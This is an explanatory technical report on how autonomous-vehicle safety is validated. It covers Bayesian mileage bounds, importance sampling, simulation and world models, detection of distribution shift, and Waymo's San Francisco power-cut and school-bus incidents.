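*n* = ln[*C*(1 − *θ*) ÷ ((1 − *C*)*θ*)] ÷ (*p* − *ε*)

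For *p* = 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *ε* a hundredth of that, and *C* = 95%, the results are:

| Prior confidence *θ* that the vehicle is 100 times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing needs a quarter of the miles Kalra and Paddock calculated, and one who is 95% confident needs none, because that is already the required level of confidence.

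If a death occurs, the method's requirement at *θ* = 90% rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas the classical requirement rises only from 275 million to 435 million. The method's requirement rises so much because it also depends on the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one per 10¹⁵ miles. In the new worst case, the vehicle is either that close to perfect or barely unsafe, and a death is extremely strong evidence against near-perfection. If the lowest possible rate were one per 10¹² miles instead, the requirement would be about 920 million miles. The requirement after a death therefore depends strongly on this lowest rate, which is very hard to estimate.

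The method can also carry evidence over to a new city or software version. Suppose a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a death and the developer then updates it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the original version did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had stronger grounds for believing that the first version met its goal than for believing that the second is no worse than the first. At 80%, an extremely long record without deaths for the old version eventually increases the miles the new one needs, because the better the old version looks, the more it matters that the new one might not match it.

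Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, with their method, no number of incident-free miles can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal. They also note that a prior that is conservative for one measure, such as confidence in a bound, can be optimistic for another, such as the expected crash rate. They consider extrapolating the falling rate of driver takeovers useful for planning, but reject it as proof of safety.

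The obvious objection is that *θ* is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be safe. Railway signalling and nuclear protection systems have long histories to draw on, but learned driving systems do not. Zhao and colleagues also point to simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the vehicle. Such a subsystem can justify some confidence, but it still has to recognise when to act. Much of the remaining confidence would have to come from simulated driving, so *θ* could be no more trustworthy than the simulator.

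## What simulation can and cannot add to road data

Simulated driving is cheap and injures no one. A developer can repeat a dangerous moment thousands of times with small changes, then run all the tests again after every software update. If the developer already has a good description of real traffic, simulation can cut the number of tests needed to measure a crash rate by a factor of a thousand or more. But that description has to come from real-world recordings, and running more simulations won't correct its errors.

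### Replaying, varying and generating scenarios

The simplest use of simulation is to replay a recorded drive with new software. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a fleet needs to record the drive only once, and the team can test every later version on it. In basic replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the vehicle does. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the vehicle, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

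Waymo compares its closed-loop simulator to stepping into a video replay. The surrounding traffic reacts when the vehicle swerves or brakes, but those reactions come from a model of how people drive, so they can be wrong. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a research benchmark built from traffic that roadside sensors recorded at real junctions. It places this traffic in digital copies of the junctions in the driving simulator CARLA, where a driving model can drive among the recorded vehicles.

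A team can also vary a recorded scenario. It can turn one recording of a car cutting in 20 metres ahead into hundreds of versions with shorter gaps, higher speeds or a wet road. Or it can generate a scenario that nobody recorded, such as a sofa falling off the car as it cuts in. Generated scenarios can cover situations missing from the road data, though they may differ from real ones.

### How importance sampling works

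Suppose a team wants to know how often its vehicle crashes when another car cuts in. Let *x* be one particular cut-in and *f*(*x*) its probability in real traffic. *A*(*x*) is 1 if the vehicle crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate is

*P* = Σ *f*(*x*) × *A*(*x*)

If the team draws cut-ins in their real proportions, nearly all of them will be harmless. It can instead draw them from a harder distribution *q*, in which dangerous cut-ins are common. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

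*P* = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*f*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)] × *A*(*x*)

This is now an average over cut-ins drawn from *q*, with each crash weighted by *f*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*). After *n* simulated cut-ins, the estimate is therefore

*P* ≈ (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ *A*(*xᵢ*) × *f*(*xᵢ*) ÷ *q*(*xᵢ*)

If a simulation makes one kind of cut-in 100 times as common as it is on the road, each crash from that cut-in counts as a hundredth of a crash. *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (Arief, Glynn and Zhao, 2018) describes this as skewing the distribution to see more failures, then skewing the result back.

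Here is an example with three kinds of cut-in and 10,000 simulated tests:

| Gap | Share in real traffic, *f* | Share in simulation, *q* | Tests | Share that end in a crash | Crashes | Weight, *f* ÷ *q* | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 98.99% | 20% | 2,000 | 0% | 0 | 4.95 | 0 |
| Short | 1% | 30% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.0333 | 0.1 |
| Very short | 0.01% | 50% | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.2 |

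The weighted crashes add up to 0.3. Dividing by 10,000 gives 30 crashes per million cut-ins, the correct rate for these numbers. If the team had drawn 10,000 cut-ins in their real proportions, it would have had a 74% chance of seeing no crashes.

The estimate has a standard error of about 19%, and ordinary sampling would need about 890,000 tests to match it. Nearly all of the error comes from the three short-gap crashes, because each has a much larger weight than a very-short-gap crash. The team would get a better estimate by moving tests from very short gaps to short ones, even though very short gaps are far more dangerous.

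### Errors that more simulation won't remove

The weights are only as accurate as *f*, and *f* has to come from road data. In this example, one in 10,000 real cut-ins has a very short gap, so a log of 50,000 cut-ins would contain about five. With only five, the true frequency could plausibly be a third of the estimate or more than double it. The crash rate could then be anywhere from about 16 to 57 per million, however many simulations the team runs.

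The method also misses any crash in a region where *q* is zero. And it assumes that a simulated cut-in ends the same way as a real one. Each of the following errors would leave the estimate at 30 crashes per million:

| What is wrong | True crashes per million cut-ins |
|---|---|
| Very short gaps are five times as common as the road data suggest | 110 |
| Simulated tyres grip too well, and very short gaps really end in a crash 40% of the time | 50 |
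| One car in 50,000 drops a ladder as it cuts in, half of those cases end in a crash, and the simulator has no ladders | 40 |

More tests would narrow the confidence interval around 30, making the wrong answer look more certain. Arief and colleagues warn of "local confidence" when a team tests selectively, meaning that the results may hold only for the environments it chose.

Simulated miles therefore can't simply count towards the 275 million road miles needed to bound the death rate. An error in the simulator, such as brakes that work slightly too well, would affect every one of Waymo's tens of billions of simulated miles.

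### Dense reinforcement learning

Real traffic has far more than three kinds of cut-in, so choosing a good *q* by hand is hard. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to choose *q*.

They began with a model of ordinary traffic, fitted to recordings from two large driving projects at the University of Michigan. The standard behaviour in their traffic simulator was unsuitable because it was designed to be crash-free. Ten times a second, the model gives each car a probability for each of 33 actions: 31 levels of braking or acceleration, and a lane change in either direction. At certain moments, the neural network raises the probability that one nearby car will do something dangerous, while all the other cars drive as usual.

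The weight of a simulated drive is the product of the weights at each step:

weight = Π [probability of the action in ordinary traffic ÷ probability in the trained traffic]

If human drivers would cut in at some moment with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the network raises this to 1 in 100, a cut-in at that moment multiplies the weight by 0.01. Changing only one car's behaviour at a few moments keeps the number of such ratios small. Changing every car's behaviour at every step would multiply hundreds of them together, and the weights would vary so much that a few crashes would dominate the estimate.

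Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the cars around the test vehicle to drive in ways that let the crash rate be estimated with little random error. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with such problems because, in almost every recorded moment, nothing those cars could do would affect the chance of a crash. The "dense" version deletes those moments and joins up the rest. In a preliminary experiment where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause more crashes, while the ordinary version made no progress.

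These are the numbers of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
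| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

In the first setting, the tests totalled 76 million km in ordinary traffic and about 36,000 km in trained traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, but they had unequal weights, so roughly 290 of them were needed to match the precision of 30 crashes in ordinary traffic. This limited the reduction in test distance to 2,100-fold.

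A 30% margin of error is narrow enough to reject a dangerous vehicle but too wide to show that one vehicle is 20% safer than another. Narrowing it to 5% would take 36 times as many tests, about 3.3 million, which is still practical in simulation.

### The conditions behind the speed-up

The claimed acceleration of 10³ to 10⁵ times combines results from simulations, which gave factors of about 1,000 to 2,000, and track tests, which gave factors above 100,000. In the track tests, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic model for these tests because even about 10,000 laps would have been a lot of work for a university group. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests mainly examined its driving decisions rather than its ability to detect other vehicles.

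Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, by which they mean that on average the estimates equal the results in simulated ordinary traffic. In the simulations, the weighted crash rates did match, both in total and for each type of crash, which is good evidence that the weighting works. The comparison doesn't test whether the Michigan recordings represent traffic elsewhere, or whether the fitted model reproduces rare human mistakes accurately.

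The method also covers only other vehicles' movements and the shape of the road. Feng and colleagues say they could add weather and other conditions if they had large-scale data on them. A Level 5 developer would need those data for every condition in a region, so the original coverage problem would remain.

One of their experiments shows how easily a learned *q* can miss crashes. When the network trained only on traffic it had produced itself, it rarely tried manoeuvres to which it had given a low probability. It therefore had little chance of discovering that they caused crashes, and the resulting estimates were too low. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that always gave the dangerous manoeuvre a 1% chance. A team that buys or builds an "intelligent" test environment should check it in the same way, against a long run of ordinary simulated traffic.

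### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), two of the same researchers, later generalised the problem on which ordinary reinforcement learning had failed. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* defines the "curse of rarity" as the combination of very rare safety-critical events and a very large number of variables, so that most of the available data contain little information about those events.

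A neural network learns by averaging over a batch of examples to work out which way to adjust its parameters. Suppose that only one example in a million is safety-critical and that the others, on average, contribute nothing to the adjustment. They still contribute random noise, and there are 999,999 of them. Liu and Feng prove that, under certain assumptions,

variance using all examples ≥ 10^*r* × variance using only critical examples

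where *r* = −log₁₀(share of critical examples). For one in a million, *r* is 6 and the variance is at least a million times larger. They describe this growth as exponential, but only because *r* is a logarithm. In plain terms, if critical examples become ten times rarer, the variance becomes at least ten times larger.

"Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles" points out that the shortage of failures to learn from gets worse as a vehicle gets safer. In perception, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual rebalancing methods handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

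Liu and Feng say that it doesn't matter whether the probabilities of these events form a long tail, while Koopman argues that the heaviness of the tail decides whether a developer can find enough of the surprises. These claims are compatible because they concern different tasks. The shape of the tail determines how many kinds of event a fleet will discover, but the difficulty of learning from events already in the data depends on how rare the events are overall.

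The theorem also applies less well to the driving model than to the network that produces dangerous traffic. Uneventful motorway driving doesn't help that network learn how to cause a crash, but the driving model has to learn to handle it. Developers of the driving model can therefore give ordinary driving less weight but can't delete all of it.

Liu and Feng suggest three remedies: training on more rare events, making dangerous situations less frequent (for example, with roadside sensors that see around corners), and building models that generalise better. They note that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours. But learner drivers have already spent many years watching how objects, animals and other people move, and some developers now hope to get a similar benefit from training models on general video.

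### World models that generate sensor data

In automated driving, a world model is a neural network that generates what a vehicle's sensors would record next, given what the vehicle does. Waymo (2026) announced its world model in February in *The Waymo World Model*. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well, in the form its cars use.

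Engineers using the Waymo World Model can supply driving actions to see what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also move other road users, redraw the road or change the traffic lights. With a written prompt, they can turn day into night, add snow or create a whole scene, and Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there.

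*Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wayve's GAIA-1, from 2023, generates future video from text prompts and driving actions. The paper's model, developed with Waymo's support, generates short videos from a road map and the positions of road users. The NVIDIA simulator in Luo's study reconstructs a recorded drive and can show it from new viewpoints if the vehicle leaves its original path. Waymo says that reconstructions break down visually when the new path is too far from the recorded one, and that its own model avoids this by generating the missing parts.

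| | Waymo World Model | *Drive&Gen* video model | NVIDIA's reconstruction simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Recorded drive, ordinary video or text | Road map and positions of road users | Recorded drive |
| Controls | Vehicle's actions, road layout, traffic, weather, time of day | Vehicle's path, traffic, weather, time of day | Vehicle's path |
| Output | Camera and lidar data | 1.7-second video, 128 × 128 pixels | Camera views |
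| Published check | Examples only | Whether a driving model reacts as it does to real video | Whether distances match those in real drives |

In its announcement, Waymo calls its simulations "hyper-realistic" but gives no measurement of realism, and it chose the examples it shows. It also does not mention radar, which it recommends for heavy rain and fog.

### Facts missing from the training data

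A generative model can't supply a fact that was missing from its training data. If a city's police adopt a new hand signal and the model has no video of it, no prompt will make the model show the signal correctly. The model might produce a convincing officer making a meaningless gesture, and training the driving system on that video would be worse than having no video of the signal.

Waymo responds that most driving simulators learn only from their developer's own road data, whereas its model also draws on the general video used to train Genie 3 and can therefore simulate situations the fleet never observed. For example, it can generate a scene with an elephant in a street because its training video included both elephants and streets.

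This answer is good for appearance but weaker for lidar, because ordinary videos contain no lidar data. The simulated laser reflections from an elephant must be extrapolations from whatever Waymo's sensors have measured, and they could be wrong in ways that nobody would see on a screen. The elephant's behaviour is also uncertain, because videos rarely show elephants reacting to driverless cars.

Generating a hazard in simulation doesn't show how often it occurs on real roads. An engineer can ask the model for a thousand tornadoes and learn nothing about their frequency, *f*. The model can produce any hazard an engineer can name, but the hazards that most worry a Level 5 developer are those nobody has thought of. Dashcam footage is more useful for finding these because it records things that happened to other drivers, although people mostly share the spectacular clips.

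Generated scenes are much better at exposing faults than at proving safety. If the vehicle drives into simulated floodwater, engineers can investigate the failure and check whether an unrealistic image caused it. If the vehicle stops, that is only weak evidence that it would stop for real floodwater, which may be harder to recognise.

### How closely simulation matches the road

Wang and colleagues tested whether a driving model reacts to generated video as it does to real video. For each scene, they gave the model a real video and sampled ten planned paths, then did the same with a generated video of the same layout. They measured the distance between the two sets of paths, then shuffled the twenty paths between the sets 1,000 times, measuring the distance again after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave a larger distance than the original split, they concluded that the model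 had reacted differently to the two videos.

The generated videos passed this test in 69.6% of 5,000 scenes. A perfect generator would score about 95%, because 5% of scenes would fail by chance. The pass rate was 69.3% with simulated rain and 67.7% at night. When the researchers stopped giving the generator the positions of other road users, 55.3% of scenes still passed. With only ten paths on each side, the test probably misses many modest differences, so the 69.6% pass rate is weaker evidence than it appears.

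A common measure of visual realism did worse. It hardly changed when the other vehicles were in the wrong places, but night scenes scored as very unrealistic, apparently because the dataset contained few of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't assess physical realism or road safety.

Luo and colleagues compared simulation with the road directly. They took 138 real drives through intersections, reconstructed each one in NVIDIA's simulator, and measured how close the vehicle came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. For both measures, the correlation between simulation and road was above 0.9. They then combined the pairs with 781 further simulated drives:

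estimate = average of (*F* − *βG*) over the pairs + average of *βG* over the extra simulations

Here *F* is the real measurement, *G* is the simulated one, and *β* is a factor chosen to minimise random error. The pairs show how far off the simulator is, so a constant error in it cancels out. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, 138 real drives combined with simulation gave the same precision as 807 real drives would have given without it.

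The gain depends heavily on the correlation *ρ*. With *n* pairs and *k* extra simulations, the variance shrinks by a factor of

1 − [*k* ÷ (*k* + *n*)] × *ρ*²

With the same numbers of drives, 138 real drives would be worth about 443 at a correlation of 0.9, but only 175 at 0.5. In a separate test on a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the simulations were almost worthless until the researchers trained a model to correct them.

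This is the most convincing use of simulation among these studies, because it measures the simulator's error instead of assuming there is none. But it has only been shown to work for averages. A crash rate would be much harder to estimate, since 138 real drives would almost certainly contain no crash to compare with a simulated one. Luo and colleagues say their approach doesn't cover rare extremes and assumes the drives are drawn from the traffic the vehicle will meet. The simulated drives also used the same driving software as the real ones, so the vehicle probably stayed near its recorded path, where a reconstruction is most accurate.

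### Training on synthetic data

Synthetic data can help a model learn even if they are too unrealistic to prove that it is safe. Wang and colleagues trained an existing driving model further in two ways, one with real video alone and the other with a million generated videos followed by real ones. They then measured its average error on real recordings over five seconds:

| Test recordings | Before | Real video only | Generated and real video | Gain from generated video |
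|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.755 | 0.747 | 0.733 | 1.8% |
| Rain | 0.854 | 0.848 | 0.838 | 1.2% |
| Night | 0.737 | 0.733 | 0.710 | 3.1% |

The generated videos kept the layouts and driving paths of real recordings, so they added new appearances but no new situations. That may be why the gain was largest at night, when appearance changes most.

*SimScale* (2025) also adds new driving, combining a fixed amount of real data with increasing numbers of simulated scenes. The real data is meant to preserve human driving habits and limit the harm from rendering faults such as flicker or unrealistic shadows. In *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026), a model called TransFuser scored 84.8 out of 100 after training on 85,000 real samples, and 87.3 when 237,000 of SimScale's synthetic samples were added. When a method called AutoScale selected the mixture,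 the model scored 87.2 with 50,000 synthetic samples and 87.5 with 100,000.

Most of AutoScale's gain came from staying on the drivable area, where the score rose from 93.7 to 96.1. The score for avoiding collisions rose only from 97.5 to 98.0. These scores come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses a simple simulation in which other road users don't react. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically measured how well NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop driving. The synthetic samples clearly helped on the benchmark, but a gain of two or three points there could correspond to a much larger or smaller improvement on the road.

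## New places and situations the model was not trained on

A driving model is most reliable in conditions that resemble its training data. Engineers call a difference between the training conditions and the conditions in use a distribution shift. A Level 5 vehicle would encounter these shifts constantly, because it would drive through towns where nobody had collected data and would keep driving as roads, vehicles and laws changed. Either the model has to generalise well enough to drive correctly in unfamiliar situations, or the vehicle has to detect them and switch to a safer behaviour. Developers have much less evidence for either ability than for driving in familiar areas. Two well-documented failures of Waymo's robotaxis also suggest that missing data is only part of the problem.

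### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

| What is new | Example | Would more recordings from the old area help? |
|---|---|---|
| The place | A model trained on wide desert streets reaches a hill town with single-track lanes | A little, if some of the old streets are narrow |
| The combination | A level crossing at the bottom of an icy slope | Often, because the data may contain both parts separately |
| The object or event | The first delivery robot on a pedestrian crossing | Hardly |
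| The world since collection | A city reverses a one-way street | Only new recordings, and the old ones now teach the wrong answer |

Ullrich and colleagues define types of shift using two probabilities. *P*(*X*) describes how often each input *X* occurs, and *P*(*Y* | *X*) describes which output *Y* is right for that input. In covariate shift, *P*(*X*) changes but *P*(*Y* | *X*) doesn't. For example, snow is more common in Oslo than in Rome, but a driver should brake early on it in both cities. In concept shift, *P*(*X*) stays the same but *P*(*Y* | *X*) changes. A driver who has stopped at a red light may usually turn right in the United States, but must wait in most of Europe.

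Concept shift is the more dangerous of the two because the scene looks familiar. More American recordings would strengthen the model's prediction that the turn is allowed. Moving to another country usually involves both kinds of shift, and Ullrich and colleagues argue that in practice recognising a shift matters more than classifying it. That is true for a vehicle on the road, but engineers repairing the model need to know the type, because concept shift means that the model must also account for the country.

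They propose starting from one shared model and fine-tuning it twice. The first round is guided by a reward model for each country, which scores driving by local law and custom. The second round adapts the result to a particular vehicle's sensors and controls. They also suggest swapping in modules for single tasks, such as predicting what pedestrians in that country will do. They call this an initial concept, so it shows how a team might organise the work but not how much local data it would need.

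### How to measure transfer to a new city

Let *e*(A→B) be the error of a model trained in city A and tested in city B. The cost of moving is

cost of transfer = *e*(A→B) − *e*(B→B)

where both models have the same amount of training data. It is tempting to compare *e*(A→B) with *e*(A→A) instead, but city B may simply be harder to drive in. Suppose a model has an average error of 1.0 metre at home and 1.4 metres in a new city. That looks like a 40% loss. If a model trained in the new city also has an error of 1.3 metres there, the move itself cost only 0.1 metres. And if 50 hours of local recordings bring the first model down to 1.33 metres, they have restored 70% of what the move cost.

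*What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study here to such an experiment. The researchers trained a planner on recordings from Singapore and tested it in Boston. They were testing a measure of familiarity, so they didn't train a second planner on Boston, and their results can't show how much the move hurt the planner's performance.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Map-building models did worse on streets they had not seen, even within the same public datasets, whereas Zheng's model performed fairly well on manoeuvres withheld from its training. Models may generalise more easily to new manoeuvres than to the look and layout of new streets, but the two experiments differ too much to establish this.

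Waymo avoids part of the problem by mapping a city before it starts service there. Waymo says that detailed maps speed up validation, so a service can be driverless from its first passenger trip. It also says that its driving software treats the map as one more input. A map helps in poor visibility and gives the software the lanes and junctions in advance, but not the local habits of drivers and pedestrians.

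For a Level 4 operator, the most useful result of a transfer experiment is how quickly local data restore performance, because the operator can collect those data before opening the service. For Level 5, the most useful result is the error with no local data, in every town of the region. Measuring this takes many test towns, because even thousands of hours in a single new town count as only one town. If a model drives acceptably in 20 towns chosen at random, up to 14% of all towns could still be places where it doesn't, at 95% confidence. Getting that figure below 1% would take 299 randomly chosen towns, with acceptable driving in all of them.

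### Signals of unfamiliarity inside the vehicle

An ensemble can help detect unfamiliar input. It runs several copies of a model and measures the spread of their predictions, which teams also use to choose clips for labelling. In the vehicle, a large spread would trigger caution. Braat and colleagues point out that ensembles and similar techniques require changes to the model and much more computation while it runs. As in labelling, the spread stays small when every copy confidently makes the same mistake.

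Another way is to look at the model's internal features, the list of numbers *z* into which it converts an input. The team stores the average *μ* of these lists over the training data and their covariance *S*, which describes how they normally vary together. For a new input it computes

distance² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Dividing by the normal variation makes the distance useful. If one feature usually varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a change of 0.5 is normal for the first but five times the usual variation for the second.

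The background can distort such measures. An ordinary street with one very strange object in it may look normal overall, while a familiar scene under an odd sky may look unusual. Braat and colleagues mention a likelihood-ratio method that corrects for background statistics. A harder problem is that the features contain only what the model has learned to encode. If training never required the model to distinguish arm gestures, a police officer waving traffic on may produce nearly the same features as any other pedestrian.

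A vehicle can also compare measured conditions with its ODD. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, apply this to a car that parks itself. They begin with what the car must be able to do, such as detect an obstacle, and list the conditions on which that ability depends. They then analyse how a collision could happen and use this to turn the conditions into measurable attributes with boundaries. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm an hour, and the worst class of fog begins when visibility falls below 60 metres. A Bayesian network combines the current measurements with what the team knows about the model and its data to estimate how likely the obstacle detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is.

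The boundaries can also be learned from simulated runs, but the learned rules can be wrong. In the paper's example, one set of rules applies to a car travelling faster than about 57 km/h in rain above 1.84 cm an hour. If the fog value is visibility in metres, as in the paper's list of attributes, these rules accept visibility of up to 2.6 km and reject anything clearer. An engineer would not write a rule that rejects better visibility. It probably reflects a quirk of the simulated runs, so people need to read learned boundaries before a vehicle uses them.

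At Level 5, an operational design domain (ODD) monitor has few limits to check conditions against. It can still warn that the rain is heavier than in any recording, but it would miss a mattress in the lane on a dry, bright afternoon because all its readings would be normal.

### Comparing a scene with the training set

Braat and colleagues at TNO propose a human-readable check. It describes each moment of driving as a knowledge graph, a network of labelled things and the relations between them, and counts how often the same kind of moment occurs in the training data.

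The software takes a snapshot every half second and turns everything on the map within 50 metres into nodes. It cuts lanes into pieces of at most 10 metres, each its own node, and links the pieces that lead into each other. Pedestrian crossings, other road users and the vehicle itself also become nodes, attached to the piece of lane they are on. The software does not yet include traffic lights and signs.

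It then searches the graph for nine patterns, such as "approaches intersection", "enters roundabout" and "vehicle driving ahead". Several can hold at once, and the combination found defines the scene *s*. The score for coverage adapts de Gelder's tag coverage:

Coverage(*s*) = min(*n*, *c*(*s*)) ÷ *n*

Here *c*(*s*) is the number of training snapshots with that same combination, and *n* is the number considered sufficient. Since harder scenes should need more practice, the method also computes a complexity between 0 and 1. This is the average of three scaled quantities: how many different kinds of thing are present, how many obstacles such as cones and barriers there are, and how demanding the other road users are. Finally,

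Competence(*s*) = Coverage(*s*) × (1 − Complexity(*s*))

If *n* is 2,000 and the training set contains a combination 500 times, its coverage is 0.25. If its complexity is 0.3, its competence is 0.25 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.175. With 2,000 or more examples, its competence would be 0.7.

Braat and colleagues applied this to part of the public nuPlan dataset, using 179,144 snapshots from Singapore (about 25 hours of driving) and 72,480 from Boston (about 10 hours).

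| Pattern | Singapore | Share | Boston | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 116,838 | 65% | 50,826 | 70% |
| On an intersection | 114,956 | 64% | 44,614 | 62% |
| Vehicle driving ahead | 19,539 | 11% | 24,571 | 34% |
| Approaching a pedestrian crossing | 5,149 | 2.9% | 11,173 | 15% |
| On a roundabout | 287 | 0.16% | 50 | 0.07% |
| None of the nine patterns | 5,457 | 3.0% | 1,618 | 2.2% |

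The shares, calculated from the published counts, measure the covariate shift between the two cities. A planner that moves from Singapore to Boston approaches pedestrian crossings five times as often. The roundabout counts represent very little driving, since 50 half-second snapshots add up to 25 seconds and may come from only a few roundabouts. One of the scenes with no pattern was in a car park.

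In the Boston test, low competence went with large errors, but only weakly. Competence calculated from the Singapore data had a correlation of about −0.09 to −0.10 with four measures of the planner's error, so it accounts for about 1% of the variation. One of these measures, the share of predictions that end more than two metres from the true position, rose from the lowest fifth of the competence scale to the middle fifth, the opposite of what the method predicts.

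Braat and colleagues explain that a planner can still handle an unfamiliar scene correctly, for instance by staying stopped behind a stationary car, and that the graphs leave out things that affect performance. Another weakness is that the method counts crossing a junction in Singapore as experience of crossing one in Boston, because none of the nine patterns uses the type of turn, although the graph stores it. Traffic drives on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, so the turn that crosses oncoming traffic is a right turn in Singapore and a left turn in Boston.

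The other weakness is in the third part of the complexity score. Before scaling, it is

*v* × Σ (0.5*e*^(−|*xⱼ*|) + 0.5*e*^(−|*zⱼ*|)) × ln(1 + *e*^(*kⱼ*))

where *v* is the vehicle's own speed, *xⱼ* and *zⱼ* are the distances to road user *j* along and across the road, and *kⱼ* depends on the type of road user. When the vehicle is standing still, *v* is 0 and so is the whole expression. A car waiting beside a school bus would get no extra complexity from the movements of the children getting off, although the decision to drive on is the dangerous one.

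Both faults look easy to fix, and the method does not need access to the driving model. For now, it is more convincing as a way to describe a dataset than as a way to give warnings while the car is driving.

### Why a detector needs unfamiliar data too

An alarm for unfamiliar scenes has two error rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar scenes that set it off, and the miss rate is the share of unfamiliar scenes that don't. Braat and colleagues report correlations but no alarm threshold, so neither rate can be calculated for their score yet.

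A detector for unfamiliar scenes needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. A vehicle that checks the scene every half second makes 7,200 checks an hour. If 1% of checks on familiar scenes gave false alarms, there would be 72 an hour, though many would come in clusters. Limiting false alarms to one every 100 hours would require a rate of one in 720,000 checks. The team can reach that rate by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more unfamiliar scenes.

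Misses are harder to measure than false alarms because a team has plenty of familiar driving data but lacks unfamiliar scenes. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 independent unfamiliar cases without a miss. The team could create some by removing every roundabout from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether roundabouts now set off the alarm. It would have to choose the alarm threshold on some withheld scene types and measure misses on others, because a threshold tuned on roundabouts will do well on roundabouts.

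Even then, the team can name all the withheld types. A 5% miss rate for roundabouts, trams and horse riders doesn't carry over to objects that nobody on the team has imagined, which may be easier to detect because they are stranger, or harder because they resemble something ordinary. Good-Turing estimation can indicate how often new types will turn up, but not how hard they will be to detect.

### The San Francisco power cut

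On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's engineers had prepared for dark signals, which the cars treat as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some dark signals, however, a car sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

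Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At around 5 pm, requests began to rise far above their usual number. Responses slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

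Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves fewer than 64 that needed manual retrieval. Emergency workers moved two cars themselves. Waymo adds that many stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the trouble with dark signals. (It also can't show how much a single car in the wrong place delayed everybody else.)

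The cars could manage for hours and then get stuck, without any change at a single junction, because requests to the remote agents formed a queue. Suppose the agents can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, no car waits long. At 120, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour a new request has 600 others ahead of it and waits six minutes.

Waymo therefore had experience of the situation, and its engineers had a rule for it, but they had not expected it on that scale. Waymo says that it set up the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. More recordings of dark junctions might have raised the software's confidence and reduced the requests, so a lack of learning may have contributed. But recordings of single cars at single junctions contain no information about a queue at a support centre. To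 find this fault beforehand, Waymo would have had to simulate the fleet, its support agents and a citywide failure together.

To address this problem, Waymo now alerts staff when such requests rise suddenly. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there account for dark signals and send fewer requests. The cars then drive less cautiously because of a single shared marking, so an error in it could affect every car in the region.

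### Waymo's cars and school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for these buses and then drove past them while the signals were still on.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo broadly deploys a software release dated 20 August |
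| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph, then passes the bus |
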